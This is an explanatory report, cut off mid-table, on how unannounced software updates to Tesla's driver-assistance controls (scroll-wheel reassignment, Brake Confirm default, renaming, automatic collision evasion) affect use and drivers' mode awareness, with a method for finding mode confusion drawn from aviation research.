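# Unannounced changes to driver-assistance controls: effects on use and on drivers' understanding

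## What driver assistance does and what a software update can change

Driver assistance functions do part of the driving while a person stays in charge of the car. Some act briefly, like automatic emergency braking. Others work continuously for minutes or hours, and the two most familiar are adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Both depend on software that many carmakers can now replace over a wireless connection long after the sale.

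A software update can make a car drive better or worse. It can also leave the driving unchanged but alter which button press starts the steering assistance, which setting is the default, or the function's name on the screen. Such changes can affect how much people use the assistance and what they believe the car is doing, even though the car drives exactly as it did before.

### The car steers and the driver answers for it

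Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows the car when necessary to keep a chosen distance behind the vehicle ahead, but it does not steer. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in its lane, rather than only nudging it back when it drifts over a line, as many cars do. Tesla, whose cars account for most of the public record on this subject, calls its adaptive cruise control Traffic-Aware Cruise Control and its lane centring Autosteer.

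Such functions are usually classified on a scale from Level 0 to Level 5, which the engineering body SAE International launched in 2014. According to a version distributed by the education campaign PAVE, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a Level 1 function helps with steering or speed, and a Level 2 system helps with both at the same time. At either level, the person in the driver's seat is still driving, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise are all Level 2 systems, and so is Tesla's FSD (Supervised), which also handles city streets.

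European law makes the same division more formally. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets technical rules for cars that many countries apply. Under its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), only the driver is in charge of the car's movement and responsible for it, even while the system is assisting. When a Level 2 system temporarily provides only steering or only speed control, it drops to Level 1. The driver's share of the work can therefore change several times in an hour, though the driver remains responsible throughout.

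Newer UN rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council objects that people become less attentive as systems become more capable, yet remain fully legally liable for whatever the car does. Assisted driving only works if the driver knows, at each moment, which part of the driving the car is doing.

### One drive, control by control

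This example uses a recent Tesla Model 3 with a scroll button on the right of the steering wheel. The *Autosteer* chapter of Tesla's owner's manual describes nearly every step in the example. Before using lane centring for the first time, the driver has to turn it on in a settings menu, read a pop-up window and touch "Yes". Another setting offers a choice of Single Click or Double Click, and here it is set to Double Click.

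On the motorway, the driver presses the scroll button once to start adaptive cruise control. (On Teslas with a stalk instead of the button, a circle on the screen then turns blue, according to *What is Autopilot?*, which Hertz wrote for its rental customers.) Rolling the scroll wheel up or down changes the set speed, and pushing it left or right changes the following distance. A grey steering-wheel icon in the corner of the touchscreen means that lane centring is available but off. To turn it on, the driver presses the button twice quickly. A chime sounds, a message reminds the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over, the icon turns blue, and blue lines mark the edges of the lane. The driver is supposed to keep their hands on the wheel throughout.

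A driver using adaptive cruise control and lane centring presses the accelerator to get clear of a slow lorry in the next lane. The car speeds up, then returns to the set speed when the driver lifts off the pedal. A minute later the driver turns the wheel to avoid a strip of tyre on the road. Lane centring cancels with a chime and its icon goes grey, but adaptive cruise control continues to hold the car's speed. The driver is now steering, and has to press twice again to turn lane centring back on. Near the end of the trip the driver touches the brake pedal, and both functions stop.

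With the setting at Single Click, the same drive would go differently in two places.

| Setting | To start cruise control alone | To start both functions | After the driver takes over the steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double Click | One press | Two quick presses | Lane centring stops, cruise control stays on |
| Single Click | Not possible | One press | Both stop |

According to the manual, when the driver takes over the steering, the car sounds the same chime and changes the icon in the same way under both settings. The settings differ in whether the car keeps holding its speed or begins to slow down, as an electric car does when the driver lifts off the accelerator.

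Drivers do not reliably notice the signals that tell them to take back the steering. *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a UK Department for Transport review of 59 studies, describes a simulator experiment in which 38% of drivers in the hands-on group were unaware that the system could deactivate itself, because they ignored the light or sound or took it for something else. The participants were Renault employees in a simulator, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this happens on real roads.

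### Modes, control assignments and defaults

A mode is a state of the system that determines which tasks it does and how it responds to the driver's inputs. The Model 3 above went from manual driving to cruise control, then to cruise control with lane centring, then back to cruise control alone, and finally to manual driving. Mode awareness means knowing which mode is active and which tasks it leaves to the driver. When a driver is wrong about the active mode, researchers call this mode confusion.

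UNECE uses more detailed terms, in which a system is off or on, and a system that is on is either active, meaning it is helping, or in stand-by. A system in stand-by is either passive, meaning it could start at once, or inactive, meaning some condition prevents it from starting. A small icon has to show which state the system is in to a driver who should be watching the road.

An override is a driver input that cancels or suspends part of the assistance. Under the regulation, its effect depends on the input. If the driver brakes harder than the system does, speed control must not resume without a separate action, but after the driver accelerates, it resumes by itself. Turning the wheel overrides the steering assistance, and this must not take more than 50 newtons of force, roughly what is needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight.

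A control assignment is the rule that links a driver's action to the mode it produces, such as "two quick presses start lane centring." Neither physics nor law requires two presses rather than one, and Tesla has used several assignments. On older Model S cars, according to Tesla's *Autosteer* chapter for that model, the driver pulls a stalk once or twice, depending on a setting much like the one above. On the Model 3 and Model Y, according to Tesla's European support page, the driver pulls the gear selector stalk down once for cruise control and twice for lane centring. For FSD (Supervised), Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* directs American owners to a "Start Self-Driving" button on the touchscreen. The settings menu is also called Autopilot on that American page, Self-Driving in the Model 3 manual, and Assisted Driving on the European page.

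A default is the setting that applies when the driver has chosen nothing. Tesla's lane centring, for example, is off until the owner enables it. UNECE regulation requires a Level 2 system to be off at each new engine start, whatever the driver selected before. Defaults matter because many people never open the menu. If a carmaker changes a default, the setting changes for everyone who never chose one, while those who did choose may notice nothing.

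### The same car the next morning

An over-the-air update is new vehicle software delivered by wireless connection. Tesla's *Software Updates*, from the Model S manual, describes the process. The car downloads the new version automatically, normally over Wi-Fi, and the owner touches a clock icon to install it immediately or schedule it. With automatic installation switched on, the car installs the update at 2 a.m. if it is parked at the address marked as home and has more than 10% charge. The phone app sends a notification when the installation is scheduled. Once an update is installed, the owner cannot return to the earlier version.

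Suppose such an update moved a car from Double Click to Single Click. The driver presses the button once, wanting only cruise control on a road with worn lane markings, and the car begins to steer as well. Later the driver swerves around a pothole and expects the car to hold its speed, as it always has, but it slows with traffic close behind. If the update instead moved the car from Single Click to Double Click, a driver who had learned that taking the wheel turns off both steering and speed control would find the car still holding its speed. Neither change would make the car worse at keeping its lane or its distance.

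People who buy a new model expect differences because the seat and buttons are unfamiliar, and a salesperson may explain a few of the changes. After a software update, drivers get no such warning, because everything they can see and touch when setting off is the same as the day before, and they still have the habits they formed before the update.

Two of the studies that the Department for Transport reviewed found that owners of Level 2 cars knew no more about the systems than people who had never owned one. Others found that understanding grows slowly with use, and that some participants still misunderstood the systems after several encounters. Experienced drivers seem to rely mostly on routines, such as one press for speed and two for steering, rather than on expert knowledge, and an update that reassigns the controls breaks those routines.

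### How silent is silent?

Whether the driver finds out about a change depends partly on how the carmaker announces it. There are four steps between saying nothing and making sure the driver knows about it.

The lowest level of notice is none at all, which leaves drivers to discover the change by using the car, if they discover it. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023), a study of unannounced changes to the AI model inside a facial-recognition system, found that users could not recognise the updates without an explanation. A change in what a button does should be easier to notice than a change to a model, since the same press now has a different result. But the driver has to be paying attention to the result, and the simulator study above gives some reason to doubt that drivers will be.

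The second step is a line in the release notes, the list of changes that appears on the touchscreen once an update is complete. Tesla strongly recommends reading all of the notes because they may contain safety information or operating instructions. They may also cover many unrelated changes. In one set that the tracking site Teslascope recorded in April 2026, an item on waking the voice assistant by saying "Hey Grok" came before the announcement that cars could now install updates overnight. Drivers read the notes, if at all, in a parked car and have to remember the relevant line later at motorway speed. Anyone who borrows the car may never see it.

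The third way to tell drivers about a change is an on-screen message, shown when they first press the button after an update, with an explanation of what it now does. Tesla can already show messages this way. A visual reminder to keep hands on the wheel appears every time a driver starts Autopilot, although it is a standing instruction, not a notice of a change.

The clearest form of notice is a choice that the driver must make before the new behaviour applies. Tesla, for example, requires drivers to answer "Yes" before they can use lane centring. An optional setting gives almost as much notice. According to the retailer Shop4Tesla, Tesla's update 2023.44 let drivers use a menu to choose activation with a single pull of the stalk. Drivers did not have to answer a question, but those who changed the setting knew about it.

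Most documented changes to driver-assistance controls sit on the second step. This is partly because release notes leave a record, while a change made without any notice leaves little trace unless owners share what they have noticed. Another reason is that UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires that the user be able to learn what an update changes. "Silent" is therefore a matter of degree. For driving, a change to control assignments, defaults or displays is silent if nobody tells the driver about it at the moment of use, even if a release note mentions it. *What Lies Beneath?* also concludes that simply notifying people is not enough, and a line in a long list is a minimal form of notification.

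### More use, less understanding

Anyone judging such a change has to ask whether it affects how much drivers use the assistance and whether it affects what they understand about it.

Updates can increase or decrease drivers' use of the system. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla drivers about FSD Beta, the forerunner of FSD (Supervised). A new release led some to switch the system on briefly to test its limits, while bugs in a release led others to stop using it for a time. Part of any change in use just after an update may therefore come from curiosity or annoyance, which can fade. The interviewees came from online Tesla forums and 91% were men, so they are probably keener on new software than most owners, and interviews cannot measure the size of either effect.

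Drivers' understanding needs to be measured separately. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) proposes that future long-running studies test whether drivers recognise a car's changed limits after an update. It also proposes that researchers track software versions so that they can trace a decline in drivers' readiness to the change that caused it.

Use and understanding can easily move in opposite directions. If an update makes one press start both cruise control and lane centring, use of lane centring will probably rise, because it takes less effort and because cruise control is no longer available on its own. Some of the added miles will come from drivers who wanted only cruise control, and a few perhaps from drivers who have not realised that the car is steering. The usage share, the fraction of all miles driven with the system engaged, does not distinguish those miles from any others.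 Conversely, a blunt message about what the system cannot do may persuade drivers to leave it off in the rain, and the usage share will then fall because they understand the system better.

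## Listing what an update changed

Judging an update requires knowing exactly what it changed, and news reports often get this wrong. The simplest remedy is a table comparing the old and new software, with one row for each driver action, such as pressing a button or rolling a wheel. The columns record the resulting mode, the default, whether the driver has to confirm, what the display shows, the maker's name for the function, and how the maker told drivers about any change. Most cells are the same for both versions, and only those that differ need judging.

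The table below compares versions 13 and 14 of FSD (Supervised) on North American cars. Tesla released version 14.1 in October 2025.

| Driver's input | Resulting mode | Default | Confirmation step | Display | Name | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches screen button while parked | FSD (no change) | Brake Confirm was on, now off | Was a brief brake press, now none | On-screen button (no change) | Was "Start FSD (Supervised) from Park", now "Start Self-Driving" | Release note |
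| Touches screen button while moving | Not in the version 13 notes, now FSD | Brake Confirm off | None by default | New button | "Start Self-Driving" | Release note |
| Presses right scroll wheel once | FSD (no change) | No change | None listed | Was a blue steering-wheel icon, now "Self-Driving" in blue | No change | Nothing about the display in the 14.1 notes |
| Rolls right scroll wheel up or down | Stays in FSD; was maximum speed, now speed profile | Sloth profile until the driver picks another | None | Was maximum speed and profile, now profile, with the speed reportedly hidden | New profiles, Sloth and Mad Max | Release note |
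| Tilts right scroll wheel left or right | Stays in FSD; changes profile (no change) | As above | None | As above | As above | None |

Tesla's updates are easy to trace because several independent sites archive the release notes for each version. For a Ford, a Rivian or a Volkswagen, an assessor could fill in the same table from the owner's manuals for the old and new software. Tesla's history does not indicate how often those companies, General Motors or the Chinese brands reassign their controls.

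### Dating the lost brake press

In version 13, a driver could start FSD from a parked car with a button on the screen. The Brake Confirm setting was on by default, so the driver also had to press the brake pedal briefly each time, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla update 2025.32.3.1 fixes ‘Start FSD from Park’ with PIN to Drive*. The notes in Not Tesla App's *Update 2024.45.32.5 (FSD 12.6.2 & 13.2.5)* describe how the button works with the setting off, so owners could already disable it. Version 14 therefore changed only the default for this setting, which affects drivers who never open the menu.

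Davidson (2025), in *Tesla's Full Self Driving adds minor feature that's actually a major upgrade*, dated the change to version 14.1.3 and wrote that every session had previously begun with a tap of the pedal. The release notes contradict both points. Tessie, a service that tracks Tesla software, reproduces the notes for version 14.1, released on 7 October 2025, in *Version 2025.32.8.5* (2025). They already include the line that Brake Confirm "is now defaulted off". Version 14.1.1 followed within days with the same notes, according to TeslaNorth's *Tesla Rolls Out FSD 14.1.1 Update with Random Braking Fix* (2025). The change therefore predates both 14.1.1 and 14.1.3.

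The brake press applied to sessions started from Park, not to "every session". A driver who was already moving pressed the scroll wheel once. That is the only way to start a session described in the version 13.2.9 notes, which Tessie's *Version 2025.14.9* (2025) preserves.

The mistaken date probably arose because version 14.1 went first to early testers. Tesla Oracle's article on the 14.1.3 rollout cites reports from ordinary owners that 14.1.3 was the first version 14 release they received, so for most drivers the brake press did disappear with that update. Anyone looking for a shift in ordinary drivers' behaviour therefore needs the later date, although the earlier one is correct for tracing the software.

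Tesla also repeats old entries in new release notes, so an old change can easily be mistaken for a new one. The notes in Tesla Info's *Tesla Software Release 2026.2.9* (2026) still describe Brake Confirm as "now" off by default, five months after the change. By June 2026, the notes that Teslascope recorded no longer included the word "now". The safe way to date a change is to find the first set of notes with the entry and check that the previous set doesn't have it. Cars also skip versions, so the "before" column should describe the software the car in question was running, which may be several releases old. Teslascope's log for the June update, for example, includes a Model X in South Korea that had been on 2026.4.5.

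A car can also drive differently after an update whose release notes are unchanged. A tester quoted by TeslaNorth found that version 14.1.1 fixed the hesitation and sudden braking of 14.1, though Tesla had not changed the notes. Version 14.1 also changed how the car pulled over for emergency vehicles and routed around blocked roads, so any rise in use that followed cannot be attributed solely to the removal of the brake press.

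The table applies to only one market. According to Tesla's instructions for Australia, as of August 2026, drivers there must still confirm with the brake each time they start from Park.

TeslaMagz's *Tesla drops brake confirm in FSD v14* reports that Tesla chose the new one-touch default to reduce friction and simplify the handoff from driver to car. That reason is plausible, and an owner who dislikes the change can restore the old step. Davidson expects that most owners won't bother, which is also plausible. A passenger can reach the touchscreen but not the pedal, so the brake press made it likely that the person who started the car moving was the person responsible for it.

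One display change is harder to date. An older Tesla manual says that a steering-wheel icon turns blue when FSD is engaged, along with the maximum speed and the profile. Tesla's American support page now tells drivers to check for the word "Self-Driving" in blue and a blue line marking the car's path. The 14.1 notes do not mention the change, so it may have come with another version, or the two documents may describe different cars.

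### The scroll wheel no longer sets the speed

Tesla reassigned the right scroll wheel. According to *Steering Wheel*, a chapter of Tesla's manual that predates the change, rolling the scroll wheel up or down adjusts the maximum speed. Tilting it left or right adjusts the following distance in cruise control or lane centring, and the driving profile in FSD. According to the 14.1 notes, rolling it changes the profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection". The offset was the margin above or below the speed limit that the driver would accept.

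Since then the driver has picked a style, and the car works out a speed from the style, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. Tesla's manual lists five:

- Sloth keeps the car under the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and changes lane as little as possible.
- Standard follows the flow of traffic.
- Hurry drives faster and changes lane more often.
- Mad Max goes further than Hurry in both respects.

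Sloth is the default for anyone who has never chosen, and after that the car keeps the last choice.

According to Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7*, the notes still assigned the wheel to profiles in mid-2026. But the accessory seller BASENOR told readers in *Tesla FSD and Speed Limits* that they could still adjust speed with the wheel. That is true only of Tesla's simpler functions, cruise control and lane centring, where rolling the wheel up still raises the set speed, according to Tesla's *Autopilot*. In FSD, the same movement now selects a more aggressive driving style.

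One owner complained to NHTSA that tilting and rolling the wheel both change the profile in FSD, that the car no longer shows its target speed, and that setting a speed is cruise control's "most basic functionality". NHTSA does not verify such complaints, but the manual and the release notes confirm that both movements change the profile.

Other drivers object that the profiles are too coarse. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, by the technology journalist at Larry's World, called the old setting a safety feature because it let him hold the car below the limit as well as above it. browncowboy, a Cybertruck owner, wanted a lower maximum speed for freezing rain, snow and canyon roads. He found that he could still set a maximum another way, but only down to 50 mph, which is little help on an icy side street. A writer at Electrek (2026) argued that drivers know things about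 a particular street that no preset can account for, and that a person who remains responsible for the speed should be able to set it. He decided to keep using FSD on the highway but drive the side streets himself, so the change reduced use for at least one driver.

Tesla confirmed in August 2026 that the maximum speed setting would not return to FSD, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. Elon Musk had said in July that a coming release would remember each driver's interventions and learn their preferences for lanes and parking as well as speed. BASENOR reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, considers letting drivers set a maximum speed an "anti-pattern", a programming term for a common solution that does more harm than good.

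Tesla removed the control before it supplied the learning that was meant to replace it. That learning could be an improvement, because a fixed speed ceiling can be wrong a mile later, when the limit or the traffic changes, and a system that knew a driver's habits would need fewer corrections. The June 2026 notes, as recorded by Teslascope, also warn that the speed FSD picks may differ from the limit and that the driver is responsible for it "at all times". The driver can still use the pedals, but pressing the brake ends FSD, so someone who wants to go five miles per hour slower has to choose a gentler profile and see what speed results, or take over.

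### Renaming

In spring 2026, Tesla released update 2026.2.9, which had a short entry on name changes in its notes. Navigate on Autopilot, which handles lane changes and interchanges on highways, became Navigate on Autosteer, and the FSD Computer became the AI Computer. According to the notes at Tesla Info, the change affected only names and text and "does not change the way your features behave".

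That sentence is accurate about the renaming but not about the update. In the United States, Canada and Mexico, the same package gave cars with Tesla's newer computer FSD version 14.2.2.5, with new vision software and the entries on speed profiles and Brake Confirm. In Germany and France, the update brought only the new names and some minor fixes. A European owner could fairly conclude that the driving had not changed, but an American who had just upgraded from version 13 and stopped reading after the first entry would have been badly misled.

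Tesla also renamed a menu, a change that the entry does not list. Tesla Info's *Tesla Software Release 2025.38.9* directs owners who want to restore the brake press to a menu called Autopilot. By version 2026.2.9, the same instruction directs them to a menu called Self-Driving. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* attributes this change to version 14.3, but the archived notes show the new name before that. An owner using instructions saved in October would have looked for the menu under its old name.

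Tesla did not give a reason in the notes. EVXL's *Tesla Renames Navigate on Autopilot and FSD Computer in Software Update 2026.2.9* connects the new names with Tesla's lawsuit against California's Department of Motor Vehicles over the branding of FSD, filed only days before the update. That timing is the only evidence EVXL offers, though it is suggestive, and "Autosteer" is easier to defend than "Autopilot". The dispute would explain the driving feature's new name better than the computer's, which EVXL attributes to Tesla's wish to present itself as an AI company.

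The pressure was more open in Europe, where regulators in several countries had called the name "FSD (Supervised)" misleading. Carscoops' *Tesla Drops ‘Full Self-Driving’ Name For ‘Assisted Driving’ In Europe* reports that in October 2026 Tesla changed the name to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites and in its online manuals. Tesla was seeking approval across the European Union, which needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, and the vote had just been postponed from October to December. An assessor would still have to check what each car displays, since the name on its screen may differ from the one on the websites and in the manuals.

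German regulators objected to the name Autopilot in 2016. Tesla responded with an online survey of its German customers and said that 98% of respondents understood what the feature could and could not do. Korosec (2016) reported in *Tesla to Germany* that the survey had seven questions. It covered people who already owned the car, so it left out those who borrow or rent one and must judge the feature mostly by its name.

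Names also differ between markets. Tesla's manual for China (*Assisted Steer*) uses the name Assisted Steer for the steering function that Americans know as Autosteer. A table should therefore list the name and the mode in separate columns. Drivers can expect something different from a renamed function that behaves as before, or miss a change in a control that kept its name, as with the scroll wheel.

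### A new car and old habits

The best-known complaint about Tesla's controls concerns a new model rather than an update. In July 2025 Simon Kunz petitioned Tesla to restore a function missing from the redesigned Model Y, known as Juniper. His petition, *Tesla – Bring Back the Double-Click Autopilot Activation!*, has 1,096 signatures. A second petition, *Bring Back Independent TACC in Model Y (Juniper) & Model 3 (Highland)*, has 293 and describes the difference more exactly. In the older cars, drivers pulled a stalk once for cruise control and twice to add lane centring. The new cars lack that stalk, and one press of the scroll wheel starts both. To use cruise control alone, the driver has to disable lane centring in a menu before setting off.

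This update would change three rows in a before-and-after table. A single action now starts both cruise control and steering assistance instead of only one of them, a double action no longer has a purpose, and turning the wheel now ends cruise control as well as steering assistance. The petitioners worry most about the third change because the car slows sharply when cruise control turns off.

In a complaint to NHTSA (2025), the owner of a four-day-old Model Y, who had driven a 2021 version for 59,000 miles, described being on a six-lane interstate in heavy traffic when a neighbouring car swerved into the lane. When the driver steered clear, cruise control switched off along with the steering assistance, and the car began braking through its motor. The driver had to "punch the accelerator" to avoid being hit from behind. This is again one unverified account, but it matches the control assignments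 in the petitions and suggests that habits formed over four years can persist in a new car.

It is less clear how many cars are affected. Tesla's support page lists a single press for cars without a stalk, which matches the petitioners' account, but the Model 3 manual describes a Double Click setting that keeps the two functions separate. Tesla warns that features vary with region, hardware and software, so the setting may exist only on some cars. Alternatively, Tesla may have restored it. The only way to tell whether a particular car has the setting is to check its menu.

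Owners who asked Tesla about the change were often told "This is by design", according to the second petition, which doesn't explain the choice. A plausible reason is that a single gesture for whichever function the owner has enabled leaves less to learn, and a driver who takes the wheel knows that everything is off. The petitioners argue that cruise control without steering is more useful on rural roads, in bad weather and through roadworks, where they don't trust the car to steer. They propose making the behaviour a setting, which would satisfy both sides. The petitions have about 1,400 signatures, no doubt with some overlap, which is enough to show that the complaint exists but is little guide to how many owners share it.

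By October 2025 Kunz hoped that Tesla would solve the problem without intending to. In *Petition Update* (2025) he passed on reports that version 14 was merging the older functions into FSD, so that drivers would no longer have to switch between cruise control and lane centring as separate systems. Three months later, in *Now More Important Than Ever* (2026), he was less sure. FSD was not yet available in Europe, newer Model 3s had also lost the double press, and he wanted a solution for drivers who could not or would not subscribe.

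### Steering that starts without the driver

A table with one row per driver input omits mode changes that software can make when the driver does nothing. FSD version 14.3.9 (September 2026) makes a "no input" row necessary.

Early reports said the new version could steer a car whose driver had not switched FSD on, and the release notes confirm this. Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026) lists a feature called Automatic Collision Evasion, which can activate FSD during manual driving if the car detects that the driver is not attentive enough, for example while reaching toward the back seat, or that the driver may have switched FSD off by accident. The feature tries to keep the car safe "and then continue driving", so the driver goes from steering to supervising without having pressed anything.

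The notes are less consistent about when this happens. Tesla's announcement, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*, listed imminent collisions first. In those cases, FSD can step in when automatic emergency braking may not be enough, since that system only brakes. The note for 2026.27.5, included in eastexsteve's forum post *Tesla's latest software update is a biggie* (2026), lists both imminent collisions and an inattentive or mistaken driver as triggers. The note for 2026.27.6 omits imminent collisions. Tesla may have withdrawn that trigger, limited it to some cars or shortened the text. An owner with only the later note would not know that the car might swerve around an obstacle while they were paying full attention.

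The pedals also work differently during the manoeuvre. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026), relaying details from Not a Tesla App, reports that the manoeuvre works on divided roads below 85 mph and that only firm steering cancels it. Tesla's *Collision Avoidance Assist*, a chapter of the Model S manual, gives the corresponding rules for ordinary emergency braking.

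| Driver's input | Ordinary emergency braking | Collision evasion, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Pressing and releasing it ends the braking | Slows the car more but does not end the manoeuvre |
| Accelerator | Pressing it hard ends the braking | No effect |
| Steering wheel | A sharp turn ends the braking | Steering firmly against the car ends the manoeuvre |

In normal use, pressing the brake also ends FSD. If the report is right, this most instinctive way to take back control does not work during the few seconds when a driver is most likely to try it. There may be a good reason, since a startled driver who brakes could otherwise cancel a swerve that would have avoided a crash. But this still changes what the brake pedal does, and the explanation is left to the owner's manual rather than given in the release note.

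An owner can turn off ordinary emergency braking for a single drive, from a menu with the car in Park. When Electrek reported on collision evasion on 4 September, Tesla had not said whether drivers could turn that off too. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, welcomed the idea of catching a driver who has disengaged FSD by mistake. But he did not want the car to take over the steering when he had chosen to drive himself, particularly because he had documented version 14 swerving for no reason. eastexsteve, whose car received the update, was happy with it and said FSD had already avoided two serious crashes. Settling the question would require knowing how often the car steers when it should not, and Tesla had not published that figure when Gear Live wrote.

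Tesla announced all this mainly on the touchscreen. When version 14.3.10 followed later in September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉北美推送FSD v14.3.10* (2026) that Tesla had sent owners no email in addition to the notes in the car. Those notes were headed 14.3.10, but their first line still referred to 14.3.9.

An email would not have informed everyone either. In April 2024 the owner of a 2021 Model 3 complained to NHTSA (2024) about a free 30-day trial of FSD. Tesla had announced the trial by email, but the owner, who was not interested, did not click "Learn More" or realise that Tesla had already switched the trial on. The owner said the car then "grabbed" the steering wheel twice, but later accepted that they might have started FSD themselves without knowing it.

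## Finding where drivers can mistake the mode

A table of what an update changed does not show which changes will mislead drivers. Many are harmless because the driver sees at once that the control has changed. The risky ones lead to mode confusion, which researchers have studied since the early 1980s, first in text editors and later in aircraft. Computer scientists have since developed a way to search for it on paper before anyone drives the car.

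### From text editors to cockpits

Early text editors had one mode for entering text and another for giving commands, and the same keys did different things in each. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes an experimental editor in which typing the word "edit" in command mode deleted the whole manuscript and then removed the means of restoring it. Norman calls this a mode error. The typist chose a sensible action and carried it out correctly, but was wrong about which mode the editor was in.

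*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, attributes mode errors partly to the user, who has lost track of the mode, and partly to the system, which interprets the same input differently in different modes. Tesla's right scroll wheel is now such an input, because its effect depends on whether cruise control or FSD is active.

The same kind of error has killed people in aircraft. In 1992 an Airbus A320 was descending towards Strasbourg at night in poor weather. Its autopilot could follow either a set vertical speed or a set angle of descent. According to *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004), the pilots confused the two, probably because a late course correction from air traffic control had added to their workload. They wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute. Instead, the aircraft descended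 at 3,300 feet per minute and crashed, killing 87 people.

Unlike a text editor, which changes mode only when somebody types something, an autopilot can change mode by itself, for example when it reaches a chosen altitude. Pilots therefore have to anticipate the next mode as well as know the present one. According to Bredereke and Lankenau's summary, Sarter and Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, recommended fewer modes and better indications of how future conditions might change the mode. Sarter and Woods also favoured signals that pilots can hear or feel, because a pilot's eyes, like a driver's, are already busy.

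### Three different mistakes

The simplest mistake is not knowing which mode is active. *A Framework for Analysing Driver Interactions with Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Shaikh and Krishnan, 2013) cites earlier research in which up to a third of drivers had at some stage forgotten whether adaptive cruise control was on. That figure includes anyone who forgot even once, so it doesn't measure how often drivers forget. A clearer icon or a distinct chime might help drivers who forget.

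People can also know which mode is on without knowing what it leaves them to do. In the early 1990s, researchers asked 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737 simulator how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Sixteen said they would pull the throttles back and brake, but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttles, which would have pushed the levers forward again at that speed. Of the four who answered correctly, one was following standard procedure and did not know why the step mattered. A brighter display would not have helped any of them, because they already knew the automation was on.

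Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, make the same distinction for cars between knowing what each mode does and knowing which one is active. A driver can know the first without knowing the second.

The remaining mistake is missing a mode change that nobody commanded. Bredereke and Lankenau studied this in a robotic wheelchair whose user steers with a joystick while software guides the chair around obstacles. The software takes over the steering without being asked, so the user may not notice and may keep the joystick where it was. Once past the obstacle, the chair would head off in the wrong direction. The remedy was to have the software return the chair to its original heading unless the user moved the joystick, so that users who missed the mode change no longer went off course.

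Drivers face the same problem when FSD starts by itself during manual driving, which it can do according to Tesla's release notes for version 14.3.9. An icon helps little because a driver who hasn't pressed anything has no reason to look at it.

### Two machines, one set of inputs

Both a car's modes and a driver's understanding of them can be described as a state machine, which is a list of states with a rule that gives the next state for every input. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed writing down both state machines, giving them the same inputs and looking for any sequence of inputs after which their modes differ. Software can try every possible sequence, a technique called model checking.

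Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One crew was cleared to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function meant to end the climb there. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot automatically began levelling off and disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with capture no longer armed, nothing was left to stop the climb. The only warning was that a word had disappeared from a display. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain remarked as the aircraft passed its assigned altitude. It levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

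To analyse this, Rushby wrote down a belief that a pilot might reasonably hold, that capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. He described the autopilot's modes as one state machine and this belief as another. Instead of altitude and speed, the descriptions included only whether the aircraft was near its target or had reached it. The program took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s computer to find the essential steps in the captain's sequence, which were to arm capture, approach the altitude and change the climb setting.

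Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had instead modelled the software's behaviour and searched the model by hand for features that lead operators into mistakes. They found the same fault and suggested repairing it by keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude.

When Rushby ran the repaired design through his program, it found a new surprise. A pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button on the way up would now disarm capture without knowing it. He undid that part of the repair, and the program found another problem. Pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off appeared to cancel the levelling-off, but the aircraft levelled off anyway. The two machines matched only after he made the button inactive during that phase. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might have side effects, and Rushby did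 not know whether his description matched the real aircraft. Even so, the episode is a good reason to rerun the whole comparison after an update, including the rows that the carmaker did not mean to change.

Searching for risky features is still useful as a quick first pass. Leveson's group identified six, which Bredereke and Lankenau list as ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes without a command, lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. Tesla's collision evasion has at least two of these features, since it changes mode without a command and reportedly limits the driver's authority.

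### The same turn of the wheel in two designs

The method is easiest to understand using a generic car with three modes: manual, cruise only, and cruise plus steering. One button starts both cruise and steering. The car comes in two designs, which differ only in what happens when the driver turns the wheel while the car is steering.

| Driver's action | From manual | From cruise only | From cruise plus steering |
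|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | Cruise plus steering | Cruise plus steering | No change |
| Turns the wheel | No change | No change | Design A: cruise only. Design B: manual |
| Presses the brake | No change | Manual | Manual |

A driver might think of the assistance as simply on or off, believing that the button turns it on and that braking or taking the wheel turns it off. This is right as long as "off" means manual driving and "on" means cruise control plus steering. Suppose this driver starts the assistance on a motorway, swerves around some debris, and leaves at the next exit.

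| Event | Design A | Design B | Driver's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets off | Manual | Manual | Off |
| Presses the button | Cruise plus steering | Cruise plus steering | On |
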